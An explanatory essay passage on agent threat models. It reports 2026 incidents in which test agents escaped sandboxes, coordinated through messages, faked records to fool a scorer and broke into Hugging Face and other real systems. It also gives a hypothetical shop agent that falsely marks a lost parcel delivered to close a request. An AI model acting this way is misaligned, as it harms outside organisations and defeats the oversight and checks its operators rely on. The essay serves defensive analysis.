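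The administrator's credential falls between these cases. The supplier of a database tool can't know which tables the shop's agent needs, but its software can often detect that a login has full access to all of them. The software could warn that anyone who can email the agent may gain the same access, and refuse the login until the developer confirmed it. The developer might confirm it anyway, but would then be accepting a stated risk, unlike the developer in the original example, who never knew there was a decision to make.

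## What changes when the agent itself exploits the mistakes?

An administrator's login gives the shop's agent more power than its job requires. Suppose the developer tells the agent to close every customer request within a day, and a customer asks about a parcel that the courier has lost. The agent has no answer, but its login lets it mark the order as delivered, which closes the request. If it does this, the agent exploits the developer's mistake to complete its assigned task, even though nobody injected an instruction.

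Threat models for agents usually treat the agent as a tool or as something an attacker tricks. In 2026, agents being tested at several AI companies broke into other organisations' computers without any outside attacker directing them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. According to its technical report, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes without direct internet access to contain them. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal service that supplied packages. Agents escaped the sandboxes through this service, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

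OpenAI describes some of the assumptions below itself, and the others follow from how it ran the tests.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Without a direct connection, agents can't reach the internet | They reached it through unknown flaws in the package service |
| Agents in separate sandboxes can't work together | They left messages for one another on the package service, which they all shared |
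| The tasks are solvable | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Staff will recognise a serious warning | On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| Repairing the known flaw closes the route | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were using a different flaw by the next day |

The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the exchange the longer they worked. An agent with a solvable task and a short time limit had less reason and less opportunity to look for mistakes to exploit.

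The warnings had begun weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service, and shut the service down. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

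METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. But of the 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. The overall share may therefore be small because few agents found the board, rather than because many would have refused.

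The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. For about 60 per cent, the main motive was understanding or reaching the scoring program, and for about 30 per cent it was finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score, but if METR is right, keeping the answers offline would not have removed their main motive.

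The agents were also mistaken about the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. They attacked Hugging Face largely to get past this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never implemented.

METR's evidence has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found no case of it lying to them, but are not confident they would have noticed. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false records of an agent's actions, which agents had created in small tests of ways to deceive the scorer.

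### One contractor, four companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and its contractor Irregular, which builds security tests for AI companies, had misunderstood each other.

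Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but most runs never reached real systems, so this isn't the rate at which a model attacks them once it does. The models needed little skill. They used weak passwords and interfaces without a login, mistakes typical of naive builders, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

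- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's systems in all four of its runs and continued each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

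Anthropic suggests newer models may behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It later reported a fourth incident. A much wider search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic says all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

Other companies had also used that partner, Irregular. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported in August that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real systems in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own sandboxes. Irregular called the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and would not say whether other clients were affected. *One vendor, four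 AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had told all three companies and a fourth, Google, in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately, with Google last.

Four companies with their own security specialists had relied on one contractor's set-up, so a single mistake exposed them all. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed this was not a "sandbox escape". That is fair, since a connection had been left open, but it makes the builders' mistake look simpler without making it look less serious.

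Closing the connection may not always be possible. Irregular argues that full tests of a model's hacking ability require internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model also took unauthorised actions there. Tests that require internet access therefore need some other limit on what the agent can reach.

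### Naive compared with whom?

The people who built these tests knew far more about security than the shop's developer, but they left the connection open, which fits the description of naivety as taking a precaution only when something in the work calls for it. The tests ran normally with the connection open, so nothing prompted anyone to check it. Trying to load a web page from one of the test machines would probably have revealed the mistake. A novice could have done that, so the set-up was naive by any standard.

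OpenAI's package service is a harder case. OpenAI had considered the risk of forbidden outgoing traffic and had introduced the service partly to limit it. The agents got past the service by finding flaws that its supplier didn't know about. S(c, e), the chance that an attack with effort e succeeds against configuration c, may have been low for OpenAI's configuration at the effort the company expected but high at the effort that thousands of capable agents could supply. Whether a design is naive then depends on the ability of whoever tests it, so an unchanged design can become naive when a stronger model runs inside it.

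Anyone who applied this definition loosely would call every broken design naive and excuse ordinary mistakes as bad luck against a brilliant opponent. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package service, and a reviewer could have questioned that sharing no matter which model was running. The decision to continue after the June alert didn't depend on an unknown flaw either. It makes sense to ask first whether a weak attacker could have exploited a gap, and to consider the tester's unusual ability only if the answer is no.

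A builder can apply the relational meaning by recording which model a design was meant to contain and reviewing the design when that model changes. Choosing a model that resists injection, as advised earlier, protects the shop from strangers' emails, but if that model is also more capable, it may be better at finding uses for an administrator's credential that the developer never considered.

### Two threat models side by side

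| | Outside attacker | Agent doing its task |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Means to steal, alter or disrupt something | Needs no aim beyond the task |
| Knowledge of the system | Has to learn the design, unless the threat model assumes they know it | Can explore from inside, but may misunderstand what it finds |
| Attempts | Costs the attacker time or money | Can continue until the run ends, in many copies at once |
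| Access | Whatever text or requests the system accepts | Every tool, credential and connection the builder supplied |

An agent begins with access that an outside attacker has to gain. Someone emailing the shop can't use the database credential until they get the model to follow an instruction, but the agent already holds it. OpenAI also concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that human attention limits it. It expects criminals to use groups of agents in the same way, so the differences between the two columns may shrink.

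Some defences work against both.

| Defence | Against a stranger's injection | Against an agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials and tools | Limits what a successful injection can do | Limits what a shortcut can do |
| No outgoing traffic by default | Blocks many thefts | Works only if shared services offer no way round |
| Detectors and markers for hostile text | Stop some attacks | Have nothing to find if no hostile text is involved |
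| Login on the control panel | Keeps strangers out | Fails if the agent can obtain a credential |
| Clear limits and solvable tasks | Don't deter the attacker | Remove some reasons to look for a gap |

Designs that treat the model as untrusted already cover much of the case where an agent finds a harmful shortcut by itself, because they check each action regardless of its cause. Meta's Rule of Two does not, because it lets an agent that reads only trusted input both access sensitive systems and communicate externally, and such an agent could still find a harmful shortcut.

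The two cases are harder to separate when agents communicate. In METR's sample, 25 of the 100 agents joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or agents were dividing up the work. A message from another agent can have much the same effect as an injected instruction, even though no outsider wrote it. OpenAI now plans to train its models to be more robust to messages that arrive through unverified channels.

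The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents what is off limits works. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. However, METR found that ExploitGym's instructions clearly restricted agents to one intended flaw, and that agents tried hard to get around that restriction. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its production software and system prompt could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Such a reduction is valuable but can't replace isolation at this scale. If each run had a hypothetical, independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one in 20,000 runs would still be about 86 per cent.

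### Does an attacker need intent?

Calling such an agent an attacker implies that it meant to do harm, which the evidence may not show. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of attempts to solve the tests. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what people intend.

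Reports from METR and Anthropic support the claim that some agents knowingly exceeded their permission, which is weaker than claiming that they wished to harm anyone. METR quotes one agent's reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A few refused or held back. Fortune, writing four weeks before METR's report, went too far in saying that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the exercise. That explanation is also incomplete, because Anthropic's detailed account reports this reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

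Enforcement can work without settling the question. If the shop's database tool can't change orders, the agent can't mark a lost parcel as delivered, whether a stranger's email or an unanswerable request led it to try. A threat model can list the agent as an adversary, meaning only a component whose actions the system must restrict, without making assumptions about its motives.

Motives still matter for deciding what else to fix. If a false belief about a simulation caused the break-ins, builders should make sure what they tell the agent is true. If impossible tasks caused them, builders should remove those tasks or give the agent an acceptable way to report failure. For example, the shop's developer could let the agent pass requests it can't answer to the staff. But OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing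 increased during one training run. A builder who rents a model can't correct that and may have no way to know about it.
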